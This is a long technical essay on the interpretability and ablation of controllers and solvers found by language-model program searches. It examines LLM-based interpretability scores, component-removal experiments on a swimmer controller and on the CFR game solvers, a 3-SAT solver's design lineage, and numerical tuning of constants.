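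Khojah and colleagues did not measure whether participants found the planted faults, so it's unknown whether the extra time helped. They cite earlier eye-tracking research in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, so some benefit is plausible.

The published example also contains two problems that a reviewer can find by reading the code. A function that converts Celsius to Kelvin has a description that mentions Fahrenheit, and it tests a condition that an earlier line has already settled, which leaves a small piece of dead code. The pendulum program's gain of 5 looks reasonable, but a reviewer would need the plant's constants to see how thin its margin is. Software engineers who review code well might miss such a fault, and control engineers might catch it, but this experiment included no control engineers and no plant.

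### Scores that replace the reader

Experiments on programmatic policies need people who know both programming and the application. Such people are expensive, so several researchers have looked for measures that a computer can calculate.

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, used language models in place of readers. One model explains a program in plain language, and another tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. A third checks the explanation for programming jargon, because a line-by-line dictation would let the second model copy a program that nobody understands. For $n$ programs, their LINT score is

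$$\mathrm{LINT} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B(\pi_i, \pi_i')$$

where $\pi_i$ is the original program, $\pi_i'$ is the rebuilt one, and $B$ measures how similarly they behave, from 0 to 1. The score uses the best of five attempts at rebuilding each program.

Bashir and colleagues first tested GPT-4 on ten short C programs for tasks such as sorting and calculating square roots. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten, but failed on all ten counterparts from a contest for deliberately unreadable code. The researchers then took 20 strategy-game policies written by another program and added lines that have no effect. The rebuilt policies chose the same action as the originals in 94.5% of states with no added lines, 86.6% with ten and 73.2% with 23.

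With heavy padding, the rebuilt policy was no closer to the original than a different policy picked at random from the same set, which agrees with the original in 73.3% of states. That baseline is high because the policies came from a single search and tend to resemble each other. The explanation was still better than none, since policies that GPT-4 wrote without one resembled the originals least. The effect of padding matters for generated controllers because they often contain dead code, although an engineer could delete it before asking anyone to read the program.

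An explanation can get a high score even if it leaves something out. In one of the published examples, the original policy prioritizes training workers over everything else, but the rebuilt policy does not. The two behave alike only because the player starts the game with too few resources to do anything else. With more resources at the start, they might behave differently.

The score also does not measure whether the program is any good. If a model accurately explains a controller with the wrong sign, the rebuilt controller will have the wrong sign too, and the score will be perfect. Bashir and colleagues did not compare their scores with human readers, whom they still regard as the gold standard. They warn that a language model may know more or less about an application than the intended readers.

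Kohler and colleagues do not use language models. They take two meanings of simulatability from Lipton, which are that a person can work out one action or can read the whole policy. They measure the first by how long a computer takes to calculate an action, and the second by the size of the program in bytes. To make the comparison fair, they rewrite each policy as plain Python without loops or library calls, as in the car example. They apply these measures to about 40,000 policies that they trained to imitate neural networks.

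The two measures, speed and size, give different results. Decision trees calculate an action faster than neural networks because each decision uses only one path through the tree, but a network can be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues present both results as support for their method. The first agrees with earlier user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. The second agrees with Lipton's argument about compact networks and deep trees, which was not based on an experiment. Because each position has one measure that supports it, it is hard to see which result would have counted against the method. The user studies also tested models that classify data, which make one prediction at a time, and Kohler and colleagues did not run a user study of their own.

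Different things are difficult for computers and people. A processor can multiply 22.592 by 0.03 almost instantly, but most people would want a calculator. Replacing `s[1]` with `velocity` would make the program longer but easier to read.

Line counts have the same weakness. Guo and colleagues base much of their claim of better interpretability on the length of their lunar-lander program, which is 59 lines. They also list cyclomatic complexity among their measures but report no value for it. This measure counts the independent paths through a program, which for a single function is the number of decisions plus one. A count by hand for the simplified excerpt they print gives 14, or 18 if each "and" and "or" counts as a further decision. The number helps in planning tests because it indicates how many cases a tester has to cover.

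Changing a number in the program can change its behavior without changing how many lines or branches it has. The excerpt fires the main engine near the ground when the vertical velocity drops below −0.2. Without the minus sign, the engine would also fire while the craft hovered or rose slowly.

Even the line counts in this study are hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues write that a longer search shortened the code from 80 lines to 59, but their table lists the code from the shorter search at 30 to 50 lines.

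Their performance figures need similar care, because the case for readable code depends on how much performance it sacrifices. Each candidate ran for only 10 episodes during the search, and Guo and colleagues do not give a larger number for the final comparison with the neural network. If they used 10 again, the program's lead of 70% to 60% is seven landings against six. Seven successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. Even with 100 episodes each, a ten-point difference could be due to chance. They also give no spread for the best program's mean reward, so another run of the search might produce a noticeably better or worse controller.

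### An experiment with control engineers

No controlled study appears to have tested whether engineers who know a plant can understand controllers found by a language-model search. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which presents readable programs for choosing scheduling rules, leaves studies with people to future work. Engineers have rated generated code for programmable logic controllers, the computers that run factory equipment, but these ratings don't measure how well the engineers could predict the code's behavior or repair it.

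A suitable experiment would not be especially hard to run. Control engineers who had worked with the type of plant being controlled would receive its equations and physical constants. Each would review several controllers of similar length and performance, some from a language-model search and some written by human engineers. The researchers would remove any label that revealed the source, since Khojah and colleagues found that a label alone changes how long people look at code.

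About half of the programs would contain one planted fault. Reversed signs, unreachable thresholds and swapped variable names would be realistic, because published controllers and their descriptions contain similar errors. Some faults should be impossible to detect from the code alone, such as a gain that is too small for the motor. The researchers would confirm in advance, by simulation or calculation, that each fault changes the controller's behaviour.

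The engineers would first rate how well they understood each program. They would then predict its next action in a few states and, separately, whether the plant would reach its goal from a given start. Next, they would report and repair any fault without seeing a score. The researchers would test the repaired program on starting states the engineer had not seen. Asking for the rating first would let the researchers check how well ratings predict the other results.

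The most informative study would compare engineers who have both the code and a simulator with engineers who have only the simulator. LEAPS gave everyone both, so we can't tell from its results how much reading the code helped and how much watching the robot did. If engineers with only the simulator found half of the faults and those who also had the code found three quarters, about 58 independent judgements in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each engineer could review several programs, but one person's judgements are not fully independent, so the study would then need more than 58 per group. If both groups found the same number of faults, readable code would have added little to this kind of check, however highly the engineers had rated it.

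## Which components of a discovered algorithm produce its performance?

An engineer who has both the code and a simulator can delete part of the controller, run it again and see what gets worse. Researchers call this an ablation. Source code makes ablation easy, because one edit switches off a branch and the program usually still runs. The result is a measurement, so it doesn't depend on how clear the code looks to the reader. It can still be misleading, which is easiest to see in a controller so small that the right answer is obvious beforehand.

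### Three guards on a tank

Imagine a pump that fills a tank. In every filling, the pump would run until the tank overflowed if nothing stopped it. The controller has three guards. One switches the pump off when a level sensor reads 90% full, and another does so when a float switch trips at 92%. The last guard protects the pump, which burns out without water, by switching it off when the supply pipe runs dry. That happens in one filling out of 10,000. An engineer removes guards and simulates 100 fillings each time:

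| Guards removed | Overflows | Burnt-out pumps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Level sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Float switch | 0 | 0 |
| Level sensor and float switch | 100 | 0 |
| Dry pipe | 0 | 0, in 99 tests out of 100 |

Judged one at a time, the level-sensor guard and the float-switch guard both look useless. An engineer who trusted those two results and deleted both guards would cause a flood at the next filling. A small formula makes the problem explicit. If $D(A)$ is the damage from removing part $A$, here the number of extra overflows, the interaction between two parts is

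$$I(A,B) = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B) = 100 - 0 - 0 = 100.$$

An interaction of zero means the two effects add up. A positive interaction suggests that one part can compensate for the loss of the other. A negative interaction can occur, for instance, when two parts work only as a pair, so removing either one causes most of the performance loss.

Neural networks contain backups of this kind that nobody designed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed pairs of units from a network that recognises handwritten digits. Removing one pair made the network misclassify more than half of the images in one class that it had still classified correctly when either unit was removed alone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-2, a small language model, on sentences that it has to complete with the right one of two names. Three of its components are mainly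 responsible for choosing the right name. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for that name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other components took over. Removing the three and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals combined.

Gong and colleagues also proved that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can give identical results in every test that examines one component of the intact network at a time. They propose removing the known main components first, then measuring how much more each of the others matters. In the tank, the damage from removing the float-switch guard rises from 0 to 100 once the level-sensor guard is gone. This method takes two removals per candidate, whereas testing every combination of only ten components would take 1,023. The engineer still has to know which component to remove first.

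Joint removal does not help with the dry-pipe guard. A hundred fillings have about a 1% chance of including a dry pipe. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the engineer would need to simulate about 30,000 fillings. Making the pipe run dry on purpose and repeating the removal takes far fewer simulations, but somebody has to think of that fault first. Reading the code helps, since the engineer can see from the guard's condition which fault to simulate.

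Deleting code that can't have an effect, such as the impossible thresholds in the ball-in-cup program, is less risky than deleting code whose removal had no measured effect. A removal test shows only that nothing changed in the runs tested. Siboni and colleagues use automated checks that look for dead paths, among other things, and count the warnings for each of their steel-rolling controllers.

### What takes the place of the missing part

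When an engineer deletes part of an algorithm, something always takes its place, even if it is only a zero. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026), summarizing work on neural networks, notes that the choice of substitute can change the result, and so can retraining the network without the part. For a controller, the equivalent of retraining is retuning the remaining numbers. If an engineer deletes the term that damps a motor's movement and leaves the other gains alone, the motor may oscillate, but it might have worked without the damping if the engineer had also lowered a gain.

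Retuning a program's constants can improve it as much as continuing the search. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took programs from the middle of language-model searches on mathematical problems, such as packing circles, and let a numerical optimiser adjust only their constants. Within 24 trials per program, the optimiser matched or beat the search's final result for 13 of the 15 programs compared. None of these programs was a controller. Still, a component added late in a search may get credit for a gain that retuning the earlier program would also have produced.

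Whether to retune a program after removing a part depends on the purpose of the test. A designer who wants a simpler controller should remove the part, retune the rest and then compare the two versions. Someone auditing a fixed program before installation should remove the part without retuning, because the audit is meant to show what the part does at the program's current parameter values. When a search has modified a known algorithm, the original version of the part is often the fairest substitute. Design 340 in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) is an example, a solver for logic problems that adds a mechanism to an existing method.

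### A swimmer with two joints

In 2026, researchers in Singapore published tests in which they removed parts of a controller that language-model agents had written for a simulated swimmer. The swimmer has a flexible, fish-like body with two joints, one third and two thirds of the way along its spine. The controller commands only the joints' angular accelerations. Whether the body then moves forward or turns depends on the water, which a fluid-dynamics program simulates. The swimmer starts in the unsteady wake of four cylinders and has to bring its head within three quarters of a body length of a target.

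The search began with a short program that swims but receives no information about the target. In each of 20 rounds, four agents studied logs and images of the flow, and each proposed a new version. The search took 81 simulations, including one of the starting program. The instructions ruled out random numbers, step counters and memorised routes, and encouraged the agents to change one mechanism at a time, or a small compatible group, so that the next simulation would show what the change contributed. The best program appeared in round 19. At 244 lines, it has 7.3 times as many lines and 4.2 times as many parameters as the starting program.

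The starting program makes the swimmer's front joint oscillate and the rear joint follow with a delay, which sends a wave down the body. In round 1, an agent added steering by bearing, the angle between the swimmer's heading and the direction of the target. The steering command has a fixed limit. From round 6, the command also depended on the swimmer's forward and sideways speed. Round 7 introduced half-cycle asymmetry, which puts more of the steering into the half of each side-to-side swing that already goes the right way. Round 12 added the redirect burst, an extra push for when the target is far to one side and the swimmer is not yet turning enough.

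The burst needs to end once the swimmer responds, so several relief terms withdraw the extra push when, for example, the joints are already moving fast or the water is helping to turn the body. These terms were revised in rounds 18 and 19. In the final version, flow across the body toward the target can also end the burst if the sideways force on the body points the same way.

The developers tested these layers in two ways. First, they took a single recorded state, in which the swimmer was turning towards the target, and calculated the controller's command as they added each layer. Because the state is the same each time, any difference in the command comes from the added layer. This shows exactly what a layer does at that moment, but it can't show whether the swimmer reaches the target, because it leaves out the closed loop.

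To test which components produce the algorithm's performance, the developers removed parts of it and ran whole episodes, releasing the swimmer at three different moments of the same wake. Without steering by bearing, the swimmer missed the target all three times. Removing half-cycle asymmetry delayed its arrival by about 13 time units, and removing the redirect burst delayed it by about 3.6, in episodes that can last up to 300 units. Removing relief terms in isolation hardly changed the arrival time.

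The missed targets are predictable from the code, because information about the target enters the program through steering by bearing, and the later steering layers build on it. Removing it therefore disables much of what follows, so the result is closer to that of removing several layers together than to a test of one layer. Similarly, the redirect burst strengthens the half-cycle asymmetry, so the delay of 13 from removing the asymmetry may include part of the burst's 3.6. Adding the two delays to estimate the effect of removing both would probably count some of the delay twice.

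The relief terms resemble the tank's guards in that several conditions can end the same burst, so if one is missing, another may end it slightly later. Testing this would require removing all the terms together, but the published results cover only removing them one at a time. The developers point out that the terms keep appearing in winning versions, and they suggest another explanation, that a term that restrains the joints may slightly delay arrival in a test that rewards speed but still help in other flows.

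Engineers could test that suggestion with simulations the developers already had. The complete controller reached the target in all 12 changed settings, which had different target positions, cylinder arrangements or flow speeds, but the developers leave open which parts account for this robustness. Repeating the removals in those settings would show which layers the controller needs there. Until someone runs that test, the three releases are evidence about only one wake and one target, and deleting the relief terms based on them would be rash.

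A term's repeated appearance in winning programs is weak evidence that it improves performance, because each new version inherits most of its parent's code. A term can survive for many rounds without contributing anything, as long as it does little harm. Better records of the search only partly solve this. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (Lin, Nian and Fang, 2026) describes a log of which functions and constants changed in each round and how every score changed, but when several parts change at once, the log shows only their combined effect.

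A later experiment extended the swimmer to three dimensions. Three searches that started from the two-dimensional controller reached high scores early, while three that started from the minimal program did less well and varied widely. The inherited code as a whole was clearly useful, but the agents kept changing it, so the comparison doesn't show which parts helped. The three-dimensional water was also still and had no cylinders, so terms that respond to a wake had much less to respond to.

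### An algorithm named after a part it hardly needs

The most thorough published experiments in removing components concern algorithms that solve games, not controllers. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system similar in kind to FunSearch, to discover solvers for small games with hidden information, such as simplified poker. A solver looks for a strategy that no opponent can take advantage of. Its error is measured by exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply, which is zero at an exact solution.

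Li and colleagues started from counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, which plays a game against itself for many rounds. At each decision point, CFR keeps a running total of each action's regret, meaning how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then favours the actions with positive totals. Its final strategy is an average of the strategies from all rounds. AlphaEvolve could rewrite how regrets accumulate, how they determine the next strategy and how the strategies enter the average. Its best program, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games in a comparison with algorithms designed by people.

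The name stands for "volatility-adaptive discounted". The program tracks how large recent regrets have been and uses that to set how quickly it forgets old ones. It also boosts positive regrets by 10%, forgets negative totals much faster than positive ones, predicts the next regrets when it chooses a strategy, and leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average, which Li and colleagues call a warm start.

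The search saw only four of the games. The other 14 served as test games, and Li and colleagues calculated the effect of each removal separately for the two groups. For a single game, the log-improvement score is

$$s = \log_{10} E_{\mathrm{full}} - \log_{10} E_{\mathrm{reduced}},$$

where $E$ is the exploitability after the last round. A negative score means that the program got worse without the part. The ratio $E_{\mathrm{reduced}}/E_{\mathrm{full}}$ equals $10^{-s}$, so a score of −1 means ten times the exploitability. The ratios in brackets below come from this conversion. WOP-CFR, in the last row, is a simplified program that Li and colleagues wrote after studying the removals.

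| Version | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Without volatility tracking | −0.842 (7.0 times) | −0.029 (1.07 times) |
| Without the boost | −0.954 (9.0 times) | −0.204 (1.6 times) |
| Without prediction | −7.029 (11 million times) | −0.905 (8.0 times) |
| Without fast forgetting | −4.192 (16,000 times) | −1.065 (12 times) |
| Without the warm start | −5.256 (180,000 times) | −2.003 (101 times) |
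| WOP-CFR | −0.802 (6.3 times) | +0.119 (0.76 times) |

Volatility tracking, which gives VAD-CFR its name, improves performance by a factor of seven on the training games and by about 7% on the test games. An engineer who saw only the training results would have kept it. Li and colleagues describe the effects of volatility tracking and the boost on the test games as marginal, which describes the 7% from volatility tracking better than the 60% from the boost. Prediction, fast forgetting and the warm start matter on both groups of games, though far less on the test games.

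Factors in the millions can overstate the practical improvement, because the score is a ratio and exploitability can get as close to zero as the arithmetic allows. A fall from a millionth to a billionth, which no player would notice, counts as much as a fall from 1 to a thousandth. For such a large ratio to be possible, VAD-CFR must have come extremely close to an exact solution on at least one training game.

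The averages can also hide the effect of a part that matters in only a few games. To limit the influence of outliers, Li and colleagues discard the highest and lowest quarter of the scores and average the rest. With four training games, that leaves two. With 14 test games, at least the three lowest scores drop out, so a part could be vital in three games, make no difference in the others, and still score zero. Such an average would not show the effect of the dry-pipe guard. Robust averages are suited to comparing algorithms overall, but an auditor looking for rare failures needs the worst score for each game.

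"Unseen" is also a matter of degree, because eleven of the 14 test games are variants of poker, Goofspiel or Liar's Dice, the same three families that the training games came from. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scores mostly measure performance within those families. Even so, testing on separate games shows much that training scores would not. Pelleriti and colleagues similarly used private tests to rescore evolved programs for programming-contest problems. On one problem, one search system gained about 1,600 rating points in the private tests, while another lost about as many even though its public score had risen.

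### Removing everything secondary at once

WOP-CFR keeps VAD-CFR's warm start, fast forgetting and prediction, and drops the rest. On the test games, its exploitability is 24% lower than VAD-CFR's. On the training games, removing only volatility tracking from VAD-CFR multiplies exploitability by 7, and removing only the boost multiplies it by 9. If the two effects were independent, removing both would multiply it by about 63. WOP-CFR lacks both parts and several others, but its exploitability on these games is only 6.3 times VAD-CFR's.

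This is a negative interaction, the opposite of what happened with the tank. The search had tuned the secondary parts to each other, so removing one made the others work less well, and removing them all did less harm than removing just one. The comparison is rough, because the trimmed average may discard different games for different versions. An engineer who removed the parts one at a time, and restored each one whose absence lowered the training score, would not have found the simpler program.

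The five single removals do not cover all of VAD-CFR, and reading the code fills some of the gap. Two of the factors that decide how much a round counts in the average depend on $m$, the largest regret in that round:

$$\frac{1}{1+m^{1.5}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{1+\tfrac{m}{2}}.$$

The left factor lowers the weight of rounds with large regrets, and the right one, which a code comment marks as new, raises it. At $m = 0.1$ they are 0.969 and 1.025, and their product is 0.993, so they nearly cancel. WOP-CFR has neither factor. The next line of code prevents the right factor from falling below 0.1, but that factor can never fall below 1, so the line has no effect and an engineer can delete it without running any games.

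Li and colleagues chose WOP-CFR's parts after seeing how the removals scored on both groups of games, so the test games were no longer unseen when WOP-CFR ran on them. The resulting bias is probably small because there were only a handful of parts to choose from, but testing on new games would settle this. They also report only one run of AlphaEvolve. Another run might have produced a different set of parts, and the parts from their run might have turned out less important.

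They repeated the exercise with a second discovered algorithm, SHOR-PSRO, which chooses mixtures from a growing pool of strategies. SHOR stands for "smoothed hybrid optimistic regret". Removing the regret-matching loop multiplied exploitability on the test games by about 19. Removing the smoothed component that makes the algorithm a hybrid, or the momentum that makes it optimistic, changed exploitability by less than 5%. The search had written separate solvers for training and evaluation. Using the training solver for both lowered exploitability by 40% even on the training games, so a search can settle on a component that hurts the score it optimizes.

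### From a removal to an explanation

If a program does worse after a part is removed, this supports the claim that the part's absence caused the drop in those runs, with the substitute used, but it doesn't establish what the part is for. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip that runs old video games. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Some removals stopped only one game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that one game happened to need in a particular form, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chip contains a transistor for Donkey Kong.

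The explanation of fast forgetting in VAD-CFR goes wrong in a subtler way. At round $t$, WOP-CFR multiplies each negative total by

$$d_t = \frac{t^{-0.1}}{t^{-0.1}+1}$$

before it adds the new regret. Li and colleagues write that the negative exponent makes this multiplier decay rapidly towards zero. It starts at 0.5 and is still 0.33 after 1,000 rounds. It would take about 3.5 billion rounds to reach 0.1. Old negative regrets do disappear quickly, but for a simpler reason: ten successive multiplications by a half or less leave under a thousandth of the original amount.

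The result of this test also depends on what replaces the removed component. To remove fast forgetting, Li and colleagues changed the exponent from −0.1 to 1.5, which makes the multiplier 0.999 by round 100, so the program forgets almost nothing. The twelvefold loss on the test games is good evidence that forgetting negative regrets matters, but it is not evidence for the value −0.1. Discounted CFR, a human-designed algorithm, commonly uses an exponent of 0, which gives a constant multiplier of one half. Setting the exponent to 0 would have tested what the search added to existing knowledge, and the difference might be small. Removing prediction has a similar limitation because it changed two settings at once, one that controls how far the program looks ahead and one that controls how strongly it favours the actions with the largest regrets.

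"Volatility" is also a doubtful name. The code calculates a running average of the largest regret, which measures size rather than variation, so a large but steady regret counts as volatile. The class stores only one running average, although the solver passes it one decision point after another. If the whole game uses a single copy of the class, as its interface suggests, the average mostly reflects the last ten or so decision points the solver visited, even if they are unrelated. The removal score would be −0.842 under any of these interpretations.

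The warm start, which leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average, has the largest effect on the test games and is the easiest component to explain. Early strategies are poor, and including them makes the average worse. WOP-CFR's weights grow with the square of the round number, so the first 500 of 1,000 rounds would otherwise make up one eighth of the average, which is enough to do harm when the later strategies are close to perfect. But the number 500 is fixed in the code, and Li and colleagues ran each of the 18 games for 1,000 rounds. If someone stopped the program after 400 rounds, perhaps because a larger game took too long, it would not yet have averaged anything. A reader can see this problem in one line of the program but not in the scores, because the test games differ from the training games in their rules and size but not in the number of rounds.

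## What do step-by-step modifications show?

An ablation removes parts from a finished program. A lineage, the recorded sequence of versions that led to that program, shows how the score changed after each edit. The two can give different results for the same part. In the tank example, suppose a search adds the level-sensor guard first. Overflows fall from 100 to 0, and they stay at 0 when the search adds the float switch. If the search adds the float switch first, the whole drop follows that edit instead. In an ablation, removing either guard alone from the finished controller leaves overflows at 0.

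The gain from each edit in a lineage depends on the edits before it and on which edits the search happened to try. The gains therefore don't necessarily divide the credit fairly, even though they always add up to the total improvement because each version's score is the starting point for the next.

### The lineage of design 340

Design 340, the solver for logic problems, has an unusually complete published record of the modifications that led to it. It is a dynamical system with feedback, though it does not control a machine. The search changed an equation that Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, in *Supplementary Information for "Scientific discovery as meta-optimization"*, compare to a proportional controller, which is a PID controller with only the present-error term.

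The problem is called 3-SAT. It has $N$ variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses. A clause names three variables and a value for each, and at least one of the three must have its named value. The solver represents every variable as a number between −1 and 1 and moves these numbers until their signs satisfy all the clauses. Each clause has a cost $c$, from 0 (fully satisfied) to 1 (violated), and two memories. The long-term memory $x_l$ grows while the clause stays violated. The short-term memory $x_s$ determines whether the solver pushes the clause's variables towards new values or holds them where they are. The search changed only the equation for $x_s$, by adding a release term $R$:

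$$\dot x_s = \beta\,\big[(x_s+\epsilon)(c-\gamma) + R\big], \qquad R = \kappa \cdot \mathrm{gate}(x_l)\cdot \mathrm{band}(c)\cdot \mathrm{push}(x_s)$$

Without $R$, the short-term memory rises when the cost is above the threshold $\gamma$ and falls when the cost is below it. The formula for $R$ is the core the search had found by design 7. The factor $\kappa$ sets the strength of $R$, and the other three factors are gates with values between 0 and 1. The memory gate opens for clauses with a large long-term memory. The "weak band" gate is supposed to select clauses that are only just satisfied. The push gate opens only while $x_s$ is below a target.

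The main steps were as follows:

| Design | Change | Largest $N$ solved | Median steps at that $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 320 | 37,729 |
| 5 | First release term | 320 | 9,241 |
| 7 | Three-gate core | 453 | 66,681 |
| 30 | Dead zone added | 1,280 | 220,176 |
| 285 | Most complex version | 320 | 3,476 |
| 298 | Back to three gates | 640 | 64,272 |
| 321 | Tail gate and amplitude factor added since 298, then constants tuned | 1,280 | 118,834 |
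| 339 | New floor under the amplitude factor | 1,810 | 691,058 |
| 340 | Constants tuned, same code | 1,810 | 95,503 |

Language-model agents wrote the designs. Like the swimmer's agents, they had instructions to make one small change at a time, but they did not always do so. Design 7 replaced most of the release term at once. By design 285, the code had grown to 183 lines and 24 parameters. At design 298, the agent discarded what the 15 versions since design 7 had added, which left 118 lines and 13 parameters.

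The lineage is partly a matter of judgement. A design could have several parents, and the agent that wrote it estimated how much each had contributed. The published line of 32 designs follows the parent with the largest estimated contribution at each step.

The sizes in the table are also hard to compare because the designs had different step budgets. Every design started with at most 10,000 steps per problem. Designs that ranked well got up to 100,000, and the best got a million. Zhang and colleagues present design 285 as complex and weak because it solved nothing beyond 320 variables. But at that size it needed less than a tenth of the baseline's 37,729 steps, and its record is what one would expect from a design that never got more than 10,000 steps per problem. The baseline would have exceeded that budget at 320 variables. Design 285 may still have been a poor solver, since better-ranked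 designs got larger budgets, but its 320 is not comparable with design 30's 1,280.

The last step is easier to interpret, because designs 339 and 340 have the same code and solved problems of the same size. An optimiser adjusted the constants, and the median fell by a factor of 7.2. The search record somewhat overstates design 340's performance. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* reports that its median on newly generated problems was 125,346 steps. Nobody reran design 339 on those problems, but its recorded median would give a factor of 5.5.

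### Gates that no longer match their names

Tuning also changed what the gates do. The formula for the weak band is

$$\mathrm{band}(c) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c-\eta}{\omega}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{\gamma-c}{\omega}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The lower edge $\eta$ was supposed to lie below the upper edge $\gamma$, but the optimiser settled on $\eta = 0.335$ and $\gamma = 0.282$. No cost lies above 0.335 and below 0.282. A reader who remembers the impossible thresholds in the ball-in-cup program might conclude that the release term never acts and delete it.

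The two factors still overlap because their edges are soft ($\omega = 0.063$), and their product peaks at 0.16, near $c = 0.31$. With the edges in the intended order, it would peak at 0.36. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the release is typically 1–3% of the baseline dynamics, which may be true on average, but it is far larger where the gates open. For a clause with $c = 0.31$, $x_s = 0.05$ and $x_l = 1000$, the published constants give a baseline term of only 0.0014 and a release of 0.030, so the baseline nearly stalls and the release is about twenty times as large.

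The tail gate, added in design 302, weakens the release as $x_s$ approaches its maximum of 1. After tuning, however, the push gate shuts off the release once $x_s$ reaches 0.091, and below that value the tail gate stays between 0.98 and 1. Zhang and colleagues call the tail gate "almost redundant", which an engineer can confirm from the constants without running the solver.

The researchers also tested the finished solver by setting one factor at a time to 1 and leaving the constants unchanged. The solver reached only 905 variables without the memory gate, and only 453 without the band or without the push gate. Setting the band to 1 makes the release more than six times stronger and also extends it to fully satisfied clauses, so this test doesn't show which change caused the drop. Without the tail gate, the solver still reached 1,810 variables, but the median rose from 109,448 to 130,520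 steps.

Removing the tail gate changes the release by less than 2%, so most of that 19% rise is probably chance, and it gives a rough idea of the noise. Some of the recorded gains in the lineage are smaller than that. Design 316, for example, reversed a sign inside the tail gate and lowered the median by 15%.

The lineage and the ablation differ most on the amplitude factor, which weakens the release for clauses with a very large long-term memory. In the lineage, putting a new floor under this factor at design 339 seems to have raised the reach to 1,810 variables. Tuning then set the floor to less than 1% of full strength. In the ablation, removing the whole factor, including the floor, left the reach at 1,810 and added 15% to the steps, less than removing the tail gate did. The four designs before 339 could hardly have recorded 1,810 anyway, because their step counts are consistent with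 the lower tiers, where the largest problems have 1,280 variables.

The published results don't include a direct test, which would be to tune design 298 separately and measure how well three gates can perform.

Step-by-step modifications show how much a search's result depends on luck. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* ran one search configuration twice from the same starting solver. After 166 new designs each, one run had reached 2,560 variables and the other 640. The better run produced design 89, which needs about 68,000 steps at 1,810 variables, roughly half as many as design 340. A lineage records only one route to a good program, and other routes may lead to better ones.

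### Separating structure from numbers

Bosio and colleagues built the separation into the search. Before a program runs, their software replaces every number in it with a placeholder, and an optimiser then spends 100 iterations looking for good values. The database treats programs that differ only in their numbers as one program, so the language model never receives two copies of the same idea. They compared this method with a search in which the language model chose the numbers too, giving both the same amount of time:

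| Task | Reward, numbers from the language model | Reward, numbers from the optimiser | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 533 | 591 | 1.1 |
| Ball in cup | 575 | 755 | 1.3 |
| Cheetah (a two-legged runner) | 159.1 | 252 | 1.6 |
| Quadruped | 62.1 | 181.3 | 2.9 |
| Unitree A1 | 33.8 | 152.5 | 4.5 |

The benefit is greatest for the four-legged robots, which need twelve commands at every step. The table does not show how much of it comes from better numbers alone, because the optimiser also affects which programs survive and therefore which structures the language model sees next. Finding out would require tuning the final programs from the search without the optimiser once. Bosio and colleagues give only one reward for each method and task, so the spread between repeated searches is unknown.

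Their pendulum program has almost the same structure as Bosio and Mueller's earlier one, but its gains are 9.437 and 2.746 instead of 5 and 0.9. Assuming 1 newton-metre of torque and a 1 kg weight, as before, the tilt gain exceeds the minimum for stability by 92% instead of 2%, and a small tilt halves in about 0.4 seconds instead of 7. The reward doesn't favour this margin, since every angle within 0.5 radians of upright earns the same point. The two programs come from different searches, so the optimiser may not explain the difference, but the comparison shows how much the gains can change the behaviour of a single structure.

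An optimiser can also make a mislabelled signal useful. The cheetah program receives eight positions followed by nine velocities. It takes the fourth to sixth numbers, which are positions, and names them `vel`. Four of the five joint commands it calculates depend on positions that the code calls velocities. The optimiser fits a gain to a signal regardless of its name, so a wrong name does not lower the reward. The optimiser probably also produced the negative thresholds in the ball-in-cup program, because it was free to move them to values that make the tests always true.

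Numerical tuning matters most when a plant is hard to stabilise. In *AI Control Scientist* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses the controller's structure and the ranges to search, and an optimiser finds the exact values. Without the optimiser, the share of successful designs dropped sharply for unstable second-order plants and for higher-order plants.

### How far can a controller be improved?

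Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Crucible*, alternate between tuning the numbers and having a language model edit the logic. They record the score after each step, which shows how the two kinds of change depend on each other. One of their tasks is to balance a pole on a moving cart, where the maximum score is 500:

| Controller | Start | First tuning | First edit | Second tuning | Second edit |
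|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bang-bang | 34 | 56 | 500 | – | – |
| PID | 34 | 77 | 110 | 271 | 500 |
| LQR | 161 | 500 | – | – | – |

The LQR, or linear-quadratic regulator, is a standard controller that multiplies each measurement by a gain and adds up the results. It had the right structure from the start and only needed better gains. The bang-bang controller needed new logic. For the PID controller, the first tuning added 43 points and the second added 161. The edit between them added only 33 by itself, but it may have made the second tuning's larger improvement possible. An engineer who judged the edit before retuning could have underrated it.

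The same pattern appeared in two computing tasks, choosing the quality of streamed video and scheduling jobs in a data centre. Without numerical tuning, the language model's edits brought no significant gain in about 60% of the test cases, compared with 20% with tuning.

Jia and colleagues summarise an algorithm's room for improvement in a single number, its tuning potential:

$$P = \frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal T}\big(S_t^{\text{after}} - S_t^{\text{before}}\big)\cdot \mathrm{sim}(t)$$

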